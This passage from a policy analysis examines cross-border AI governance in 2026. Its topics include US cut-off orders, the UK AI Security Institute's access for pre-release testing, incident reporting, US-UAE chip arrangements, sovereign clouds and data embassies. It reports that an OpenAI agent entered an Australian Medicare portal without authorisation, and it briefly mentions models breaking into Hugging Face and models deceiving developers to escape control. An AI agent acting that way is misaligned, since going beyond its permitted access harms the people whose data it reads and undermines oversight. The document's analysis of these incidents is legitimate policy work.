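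If an Australian ministry used DeepSeek's model through an American provider, the Chinese government could not switch it off, but the US government could order the provider to stop. DeepSeek might promise the Australian government to repair a flaw, but each provider would decide whether to install the repaired version and what filters to add. A provider could halt a dangerous model on its own machines within minutes, but an attacker could move to another provider just as quickly.

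The November 2026 rule seems not to affect most of this business, because a provider serving an Australian ministry is not normally renting chips for a Chinese company. A Chinese developer that rented the servers itself could cross the threshold, so the rule may push Chinese developers to publish their weights and let others run them.

### Would suppliers lose their customers?

Suppliers have a commercial reason to resist being used for coercion, because customers may leave a company that a foreign government can use against them. Heim and colleagues raised a related concern in 2024, warning that oversight duties could make it harder for American cloud companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. In February 2026, CNAS described sovereign AI partly as a hedge against the United States changing the rules or using other countries' dependence as leverage.

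Some evidence suggests that customers are leaving foreign providers. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about 40 per cent of the model projects in the index now train their own models from scratch, because governments worry that foreign providers may cut them off. About half the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner. Microsoft's pledge to go to court suggests that it also takes this risk seriously.

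But moving away from American suppliers is slow and seldom complete. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid an American cloud company usually fills it with American chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a project outside China doing entirely without American technology in the near future.

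Suppliers also lose customers through cut-offs that their own government orders. Microsoft or Nvidia can lobby against a cut-off, but refusing to carry out a lawful one risks prosecution at home, which will usually worry the company more than the gradual loss of foreign business. CNAS therefore urges Washington to make access to American technology more predictable and reliable. The November rule does little for predictability, because it gives officials another ground for sending is-informed letters, and they have said they may add countries to the five that already need licences.

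## Why do testing and incident reporting across borders break down?

Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model for testing. It tests frontier models before release because developers, most of them American, have agreed to let it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the British government told Parliament developers gave the institute early access because they respected it. In September 2026 the US government intervened, and that respect was no longer enough to secure access.

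### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute their new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the developers were American.

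The reasoning is easy to understand when a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, because whoever tests it first can repair their own networks first. The delay does Britain little harm while only a few trusted American organisations can use the model. It does more harm if the developer releases the model to the public soon after the American review, because AISI has no time to test it before the release.

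Anthropic had already held one model back, announcing that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this dispute as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, which makes the decision sound like the company's own. AISI gave a milder account in a letter, saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled out the institute. OpenAI's actions are less clear. The company declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the press reports do not identify a model that it withheld.

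Much of the story comes from unnamed sources. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that Politico relied on the senior official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic's announcement and AISI's letter, which are on the record, establish that AISI lacked the model but not that the White House was the reason.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters asked the administration and both companies about this and got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

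That is the best public evidence that AISI has its access back, but it is weaker than it looks. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, while the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The restriction may have been wider than Politico described, because The Telegraph's report also covered Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan did not name all the models that AISI was testing. He spoke of having worked to "retain" access, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost it more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government does not comment regularly on which models AISI tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so outsiders can't check.

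When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he was confident that AISI could test the current generation of models, but said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent that access is, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This is another case of the commitment problem, because the White House can repeat its request for the next model and the developers have not promised AISI anything that would oblige them to refuse.

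An American review would delay AISI less if it could use the results. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that AISI is the stronger tester. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about tests on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the developers may leave out what American officials want to keep secret. CAISI also has a smaller budget, at $15 million a year compared with nearly $90 million for AISI, according to a commentary by the policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

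Other countries' institutes had worried about their access since the June order against Anthropic. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reported in July that delegates at a meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier information from the US government before it took similar steps. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework for the voluntary American reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If he did, AISI could at least see whether the framework allows for foreign testers.

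### What shared safety work can give away

A government may also hesitate to share safety work because of what the other side would learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers of cooperation between rivals, using the United States and China as its main case. Safety research may make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It may help a rival catch up, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment the partners share. It may reveal secrets about something other than AI. For instance, researchers need to know where a country's power grid is weak to estimate what a model could do to it. Finally, a partner may use the joint work to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in software that both sides will use.

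Bucknall and colleagues then considered four areas of research and judged two of them less challenging than the others.

| Area | Example | Main worries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may plant a backdoor | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries may push standards that favour them | Less challenging |
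| Infrastructure | Building a computing cluster for joint safety research | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks | Testers may share secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because the two sides can restrict it to claims they have already made to each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with cameras, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A check on compute could similarly confirm how much a developer used without revealing what it was training. The difficulty is that a backdoor in the verification tools would let a country fake compliance with an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

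Cooperating on protocols is relatively safe because they mostly contain common knowledge. Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, though shared software for running tests seems fairly harmless.

Countries have reason to withhold evaluation methods from rivals, because the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability can also make it more useful. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A country that shares a better method may therefore improve a rival's models. Rivals could begin with tests for false or biased content, which carry less of this risk, but those are not the tests that a government worried about cyber-attacks most wants to see.

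These are expert judgements, and the paper contains no measurements of how much information each kind of work leaks. It also leaves out the benefits. Joint tests of cyber ability might be the riskiest option and still be worth doing if both sides would otherwise underestimate a dangerous model. The paper's older examples suggest that the risk depends more on the details of the work than on its category. In the early 1960s the United States was able to give the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, whereas jailbreaks are harder to describe safely.

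The dispute between allies over AISI concerned an area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as more challenging. Incident reporting seems easier on their account, because they list standards for it under protocols. Two governments could agree quickly on a report form, since a blank form contains no secrets. But they could still send each other very little, because a completed report may describe which safeguard failed and how the model got past it.

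### Other ways to get a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the developer's service or, if necessary, to the source code. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has since issued its first binding requests for information.

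A developer can't refuse such a request as it could refuse one from AISI, and a phone call from the White House would not excuse it from complying. If the US government formally forbade the disclosure, the developer would have to break one government's law or the other's. Cloud companies face a similar conflict between the CLOUD Act and European data law.

But the AI Office's power would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model with which AISI's trouble began. The AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. A developer that dislikes the rules can also release a model in Europe late, or not at all. The AI Office evaluates models mainly to check compliance and investigate serious risks, whereas AISI's agreements are meant to give it access before release. When those agreements work, AISI may therefore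 see a new model earlier than the AI Office, even though only the AI Office can fine the developer.

China's open-weight models offer a third route. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers therefore probably used the hosted model, as a customer would, unless Moonshot gave them the weights early. A developer that hosts a model can record what testers ask it, including questions that reveal what they know about attacks. Testers avoid this by running the weights on their own machines, where they can also remove safeguards without asking anyone.

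Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, neither the company nor the Chinese government can stop Britain's AISI from testing the model. Britain therefore has more secure access to a Chinese open-weight model than to a closed model from the United States, its ally.

But tests of published weights come too late to prevent the release. AISI can warn network defenders, but nobody can recall the copies. Foreign testers may also lose this option. Lee and Hedlin report that the Chinese government has sent officials to the country's developers to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. If Moonshot kept its next model on its own servers, foreign testers would have to ask a Chinese company, and perhaps the Chinese government, for access.

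### An agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as by using websites and running programs. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing on the incident took place on 6 October. Six days later, Narayan said in his speech in London that the agent had looked at information on a government website without authorisation.

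The Australian government therefore went without notice for at least ten weeks, even if the access happened on the last day of June. Only part of that delay was OpenAI's choice. The company had known about the access for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it made the discovery, and before that it was unaware of what its agent had done.

It is hard to find a law that required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

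| When | Who knew | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| June: the agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody | None yet, because the deadlines run from suspicion or discovery |
| August: OpenAI discovers it | OpenAI | No American federal duty; California's law probably did not cover it; Australia's main duty falls on whoever holds the data |
| 10 September: OpenAI tells the Australian government | OpenAI and the government | If it suspected a serious breach of personal data, the agency had to assess it, normally within 30 days |
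| 6 October: the hearing | The public | No new duty, though the agency's 30 days were still running |

Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. In this case a government agency held the information, but it could not assess a breach it had not heard about. The company knew about the breach but had no duty to notify under this rule because it did not hold the information. The law rests on the assumption that the victim of an intrusion will find out first, which is reasonable when the intruder is a criminal who won't tell anyone. When the intruder is an AI agent, the developer has the records and may not want to hide them, so it is often best placed to warn the victim. Whether the agency had to notify anyone depends on what the agent saw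 and how much harm that could do.

California, where OpenAI is based, has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to escape control. An agent that reads a page it should not have seen would qualify only in unusual circumstances. Even if it did, OpenAI would normally have reported it to the state's emergency office, which has no duty to inform the Australian government.

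Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major damage and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Unauthorised access to an Australian website does not fit that list well, particularly if it affected nobody in Europe.

None of these laws was written for an AI agent that does modest harm in another country while its developer holds the evidence. OpenAI appears to have told Australia about the incident without facing a legal deadline. If so, that is some evidence that a developer will disclose an embarrassing incident voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about other incidents, because the public learns only of those that companies disclose or outsiders discover.

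The obvious fix is to require developers to report incidents, but so far governments have been more inclined to require reports from victims. Butcher reports that Britain planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make companies that run critical infrastructure report more about AI-related breaches. A British power company that noticed an agent in its systems would have to tell the government. If the company noticed nothing, as seems to have happened in Australia, the rule would not help until someone at the developer spoke up.

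On 9 October, three days after the hearing, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw this as a sign that the administration's opposition to binding requirements was shifting. Lee and Hedlin write that the task force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks but is not a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. Reports would also go only to the US government, and Australia would see them only if American officials passed them on.

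### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have tried to arrange that last step. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He put the idea to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving out chips was probably wise, since neither side was likely to make concessions on them to get a warning system. Within a week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that a new dialogue on the technology would meet by November, according to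 Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Such a channel could be useful because an accident with an AI agent may look like an attack. Suppose the portal that OpenAI's agent entered had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Chinese investigators who traced the traffic to an American company might have concluded that an American intelligence agency was behind it. A quick message explaining that a commercial agent had entered by accident could calm them, if they believed it. A spy would send the same message, so it would help to attach records that the Chinese side could check, though those records might reveal how the agent got in.

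On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). About a week later, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational and that communication had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact may be enough in a serious crisis. It is less suited to a technical warning that an engineer has to understand within hours, perhaps when the official is unavailable or no longer in office.

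Bessent had said the two sides would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced models. Sharing testing methods falls in the area that Bucknall and colleagues found more challenging, and the week of the summit was a bad time to pursue it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced its new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

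The day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Reuters' report of the interview, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Xi said the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent's is much more specific. The White House had not yet published its own summary on 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

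The agreement on military decisions goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which said that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement seems to cover major conventional operations too. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major.

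Keeping humans in charge of military decisions also does little for incident reporting. Neither OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal nor the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were making military decisions. A government could keep a human in charge of every missile and still have no information to give a neighbouring country whose health records an agent had just read. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

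### What governments don't know

Lee and Hedlin's main argument is that a government can share only what it knows, even when it has a working channel to other governments. They write that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading American developers signed with Trump in September commits them to identifying and correcting safety problems, but it does not require them to report those problems to a regulator and sets no deadlines.

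In the example of the Chinese ministry, an American official would have had no warning to send before August, because OpenAI did not yet know about the access. From August on, OpenAI could have told the US government, which might have told China, or it could have investigated further, asked its lawyers and waited. It might have waited for fear of lawsuits, or of an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The US government could therefore promise China prompt warnings in good faith and still fail to give one because OpenAI had not told it about the access.

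An official who learns of an incident from a company may still be unable to pass the information on. A developer that reports a flaw to its home government expects officials to protect the details until it has repaired the flaw. If it thinks they will forward the report to a rival, or to a country where its competitors are based, it may report less. Officials might avoid this problem by sending only a short notice of which system the agent entered and when, without explaining how. The Australian agency could have used such a notice in August to check its records.

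China's government has much more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin think it would also struggle to provide the channel. Responsibility for AI is split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the main economic planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand a company's models or read its internal logs. An American official who called Beijing about a misbehaving Chinese agent might reach someone who had the authority to act but didn't know what the agent had done.

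Open-weight models make incident reporting harder because their developers may know no more about an incident than their governments do. OpenAI could use its own records to reconstruct what its agent had done. But if someone in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and builds an agent from it, Moonshot receives no record of what the agent does. Even if a law required the company to report everything it knew, Moonshot would have nothing to report. The first warning would have to come from whoever ran the agent or from the owner of the system it entered.

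## How do agreements between states differ from arrangements in the digital supply chain?

State-level arrangements are treaties, memoranda and declarations between governments. Supply-chain arrangements are contracts, licences, access policies or technical settings, either between companies or between a company and a government that is its customer. When the US government promises to warn China about accidents, it depends on companies that never made that promise. Similarly, a developer that promises steady service to a foreign ministry depends on its home government, which made no such promise.

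| | State-level arrangement | Supply-chain arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The governments that sign a treaty, and companies only through those governments' laws; a declaration usually binds nobody | The companies and customers that sign, including a government that signs as a customer |
| How fast the parties can make it | Days for a declaration, often years for a treaty | Minutes for a technical setting, months for a large contract |
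| How fast a party can end it | At once for a declaration, often after a notice period for a treaty | Often on 30 days' notice, or at once if the law requires it |
| Who checks compliance | Inspectors, if the text provides for them | The supplier, from its own records, and sometimes an auditor |
| What follows a breach | Protest, retaliation or, occasionally, arbitration | Limited damages, or loss of the service |
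| What happens when a government changes | A treaty continues until someone withdraws; a new government can ignore a declaration | The contract continues, but both companies must obey any new law |

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Contracts generally do not bind outsiders either. Even if the Australian ministry in the earlier example has a contract with the Californian developer, the US government can still forbid the service, and the contract will usually allow for that. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has for years let the company close an account on 30 days' notice for any reason, or immediately to comply with the law or a government's request. The ministry could negotiate longer notice, but an American supplier is unlikely to promise to break American law.

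Suppose Australia and the United States signed a treaty guaranteeing an Australian ministry access to an American developer's AI model. The developer would still hold the passwords and encryption keys, and would still be able to shut the model off. It could retire the model, or block the ministry for breaking its usage policy, and neither government would have broken the treaty. To prevent this, the United States would need a domestic law requiring the developer to keep serving the ministry. Signing the treaty might not be enough, because the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being enforceable in American courts.

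Companies can change their terms much faster than governments can change a treaty. In September 2025 Anthropic updated its terms to stop serving companies with majority owners in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies were based. A developer can therefore block a dangerous use on the day it discovers it. But a customer that has reorganised its work around a developer's model may not hear about new terms until they take effect.

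Contracts also offer little compensation. Cloud suppliers commonly limit their liability to about what the customer paid in the previous year. A ministry that pays $1 million a year and loses $5 million worth of work could recover at most about $1 million, and probably nothing if the supplier was obeying an order. If another state broke a treaty, the ministry's government could retaliate, which might hurt that state more than paying capped damages would, but few governments would start a quarrel with an ally over one ministry's software.

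### The terms between the United States and the UAE

The American arrangement with the UAE uses both forms. In the US Department of Commerce's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, from May 2025, the United States agrees to help with a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, "while meeting robust US security standards". The two governments also agree to ease Emirati investment in the United States and to form a working group within 30 days. The framework doesn't specify the standards, who judges whether the UAE has met them, or what either side may do if the other doesn't keep its commitments.

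The working group first met on 26 March 2026, ten months later, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). At the meeting, Emirati officials said they would align more closely with American technology and standards while preserving their country's "sovereign decision-making". According to another, more specific announcement by the US Department of Commerce, the UAE has committed to stop anyone from diverting the technology and to work with the United States on stricter customer checks. The computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers.

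The United States gave part of this legal force in a July 2026 rule that lets named companies receive advanced chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, also approves the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies listed. Approval doesn't override separate American rules on dangerous uses and users, including the rule on military-intelligence users that the Commerce Secretary cited against Anthropic in June.

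The rule is an American regulation, and the UAE is not a party to it. The US agency made it without advance notice or public comment and could amend it in the same way. The agency intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this intention appears only in the rule's introduction. Transactions with MGX therefore still need individual review. The law firm expects the rule to be a template for other partners.

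US policy changes have so far helped the UAE. In January 2025, the Biden administration left it off the list of favoured countries in the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen months later, the Trump administration had moved it into a favoured group for export controls. A later administration could reverse this without breaking any promise in the framework.

American officials have several ways to check on the chips. The export-control agency keeps an officer in the UAE. The National (2025) reported that in July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the arrangement "trust-but-verify" and said an inspector could simply visit a data centre and "count the racks". According to UAE Perspectives, a promotional website, the Emirati ambassador has promised regular audits and third-party checks at the Abu Dhabi site.

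Counting racks would reveal missing machines, but not who was using the rest. G42, the Emirati company building the site, is piloting a system to monitor that use. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system uses cryptography to track the work on G42's chips and lets American partners see in real time whether anyone unauthorised has access. The embassy is promoting the partnership, so its description is weak evidence that the system works. The embassy also quotes Jacob Helberg, the senior State Department official for economic affairs, who calls the system voluntary. G42 has a strong reason to continue with it, because the company's licence-free access to chips ends in April 2027 unless the US agency extends it.

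The chips have also arrived gradually. The US government approved thousands of them in November 2025, on condition that the UAE gave security assurances, and the first batch had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). If the UAE had broken those assurances after the first batch, the United States could have withheld the rest.

G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft looks more like an ordinary supply-chain arrangement, although its central document is titled "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The embassy says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The companies consulted both governments, but that didn't make either government a party. Microsoft can hold G42 to the standards, but neither company can use them to stop a new American export rule.

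The framework and the July rule mostly concern chips, which an inspector can count. Neither forbids the host from copying model weights or entitles customers in the UAE to notice before a cut-off.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and other inputs that AI needs. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 governments and other bodies had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages cooperation on technologies that include frontier models. It also says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind AI. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and a government that tries and fails to provide access has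 not broken it.

The order against Anthropic came six months later. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed, but their citizens lost access to the two models along with everyone else. On 25 June, while the order was in force, 35 countries signed a separate statement on opportunity in AI. Helberg said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

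In March the Carnegie Endowment described Pax Silica's offer of access as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, with no licensing requirements attached "yet". CEPA, an American think tank, criticises Pax Silica for unclear membership criteria and vague commitments. Even so, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply-chain security, which governments can fulfil by holding meetings.

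Ten of the participants, including the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. It covers two categories they want to protect, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), sensitive technologies include software and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Model weights seem to qualify, although the text does not mention them. Critical infrastructure includes the digital systems, energy and communications on which AI supply chains depend, so a large data centre would probably qualify.

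The signatories describe protecting these things as "a shared endeavor" and plan to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five, including one on security and resilience. The declaration provides for no inspections, notice periods or penalties. Because it treats the signatories as partners against outsiders, it also has no procedure for when one suspects another. A developer that thought the host government had copied its weights could cite the word "theft" in the definition, but would have nobody to complain to under the declaration.

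The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department announced a new rule on chips and remote computing that puts Singapore's cloud companies and some Israeli chip designers at a disadvantage. American officials may have warned the two governments privately, but the declaration did not require them to.

Shared definitions could still help later, for instance if the signatories wanted to pass matching criminal laws against weight theft. More governments may also join. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. A larger Pax Silica might therefore make a wider agreement harder to reach.

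### Sovereign clouds

A government can also buy protection through its contracts with suppliers. In a sovereign cloud, the supplier promises that data will stay in a particular country or region, and usually that local staff will run the service. How much this protects the customer depends on who owns the operator and who can update the software.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of the company. This makes a remote shutdown harder, but Amazon still owns the subsidiaries, and the US government can give orders to Amazon.

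In France, the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own a cloud company called Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. The US government has less legal power over these owners than over Microsoft, but it could still forbid Microsoft to supply updates. To reassure European customers, Microsoft has promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them in an emergency. Those partners could then keep the service running for a while if they had engineers who understood the code.

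Sovereign cloud offers protect the cloud better than they protect a model running on it. The June 2026 order applied to two named models, wherever Anthropic provided them. A sovereign cloud in Europe that offered Fable 5 would have had to stop offering it, even if all its other services continued.

Google goes further by letting customers run its Gemini models in their own buildings, on machines with no internet connection. A foreign government could forbid Google to supply the next version, but Google could not switch off the existing one remotely or stop it quickly if someone found a serious flaw. Because the weights are in the customer's building, Google has to rely on the chips' encryption more than it would in its own data centre.

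### Data embassies

In a data embassy, a government keeps computers it controls in another country, and the host promises by treaty to leave them alone. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in June 2017, so that Estonia could keep functioning if an attack or invasion destroyed its systems at home. Estonia keeps copies of essential records in Luxembourg, including its population and land registers.

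Estonia rents space in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg state and controls its own systems there. Because a server room is not a diplomatic mission, the two governments could not simply rely on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, so they wrote similar protections into their own agreement. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's authorities cannot search or requisition them and need Estonia's approval to enter. If Luxembourg breaks the treaty, Estonia's control of the systems still gives it some protection.

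The arrangement between Estonia and Luxembourg works partly because Estonia owns the data and, as a state, can sign a treaty. The Californian developer can't, so the US government would have to sign for it, which would give the US government more influence over the Gulf site. Luxembourg also has little use for Estonia's land register, whereas many governments would like a copy of a frontier model. Luxembourg does not need to inspect what Estonia stores, but a host that gave a frontier model the same immunity would give up its right to test the model or halt it in an emergency.

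Saudi Arabia has considered extending the idea to companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of protected data centre. A foreign government could have a "private hub" for its own use under an agreement with the Saudi government. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under such an agreement, and the foreign country's law would apply. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider would store customers' content under the law of an approved foreign country, and Saudi authorities would help that country's courts enforce their orders.

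The second or third kind of hub would be a considerable concession to a developer worried about Saudi courts. But choosing American law would make matters worse for a customer worried about Washington, because American courts could then issue orders about content in Saudi Arabia with Saudi help. If enacted, the draft would be an ordinary Saudi law that the government could later change. An agreement with the developer's home government would make changing it more awkward, at least for the first two kinds of hub.

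### One promise, drafted twice

Suppose everyone in the three-country example agrees on this promise: the host may test the model but not copy it, and no one will cut off access without 90 days' notice. The developer, the cloud company and the Gulf state's technology ministry could put it in a contract:

> The Ministry may test the Model through the account described in Annex A. Neither the Ministry nor the Cloud Company shall copy the weights or help anyone else to do so. No party shall interrupt access without at least 90 days' written notice, unless a law or government order requires it to act sooner.

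The United States and the Gulf state could also put it in a treaty:

> The Host State may test the Model as described in Annex A. It shall not copy the weights, or order or allow anyone on its territory to do so. Neither State shall interrupt access, or order a company to do so, without giving the other at least 90 days' notice, unless its essential security interests require it.

| Party | What holds under the contract | What holds under the treaty |
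|---|---|---|
| Developer | It must allow the tests and give notice, unless an order prevents it | Nothing, until American law requires the same |
| Cloud company | It must not copy the weights and must give notice, unless an order prevents it | Nothing, until the law of the host or its home country requires the same |
| Host government | The ministry must not copy the weights or interrupt access, but other agencies may claim that the contract doesn't bind them | No part of the state may copy the weights, and the state must give notice unless it invokes its security |
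| Home government | Nothing | It must let the host test the model and give notice unless it invokes its security |

Neither the contract nor the treaty would justify the words "no one". Signing both would close some of the gaps, because the contract would cover the developer's own decisions and the treaty would cover the home government's orders. However, an order like the one in June 2026 would still excuse the developer under the contract, and the US government would still invoke national security as an exception under the treaty.

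Without those exceptions, the notice period would have delayed the order of 12 June until at least 10 September. The US government withdrew the order on 30 June, so the two sides would have had time to repair the flaw before any customer lost access.

But 90 days is much too long if people are using the model to attack hospitals. A better draft might let any party halt the model at once if it names the fault in writing, and require that party to restore access after 14 days unless an independent tester confirms that the danger remains. The June order would not have met the first condition, since the letter did not identify a fault. A false alarm would still leave the ministry without service for two weeks.

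The ban on copying the weights needs a different kind of enforcement. If the host ministry breaks the contract, the developer may have to sue in the host's own courts, unless the ministry has agreed to arbitration abroad and waived its immunity. A tribunal can award damages, but they won't make the weights secret again. Under the treaty, the developer has to ask the US government to complain on its behalf, which may care more about a military base in the same country.

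Annex A, which the parties could attach to either the contract or the treaty, may therefore matter more than the main text of either. If the annex lets the developer keep the decryption keys and lets the ministry test the model only through an account, an official who wants a copy must also get past the encryption.

### Satellites and nuclear fuel

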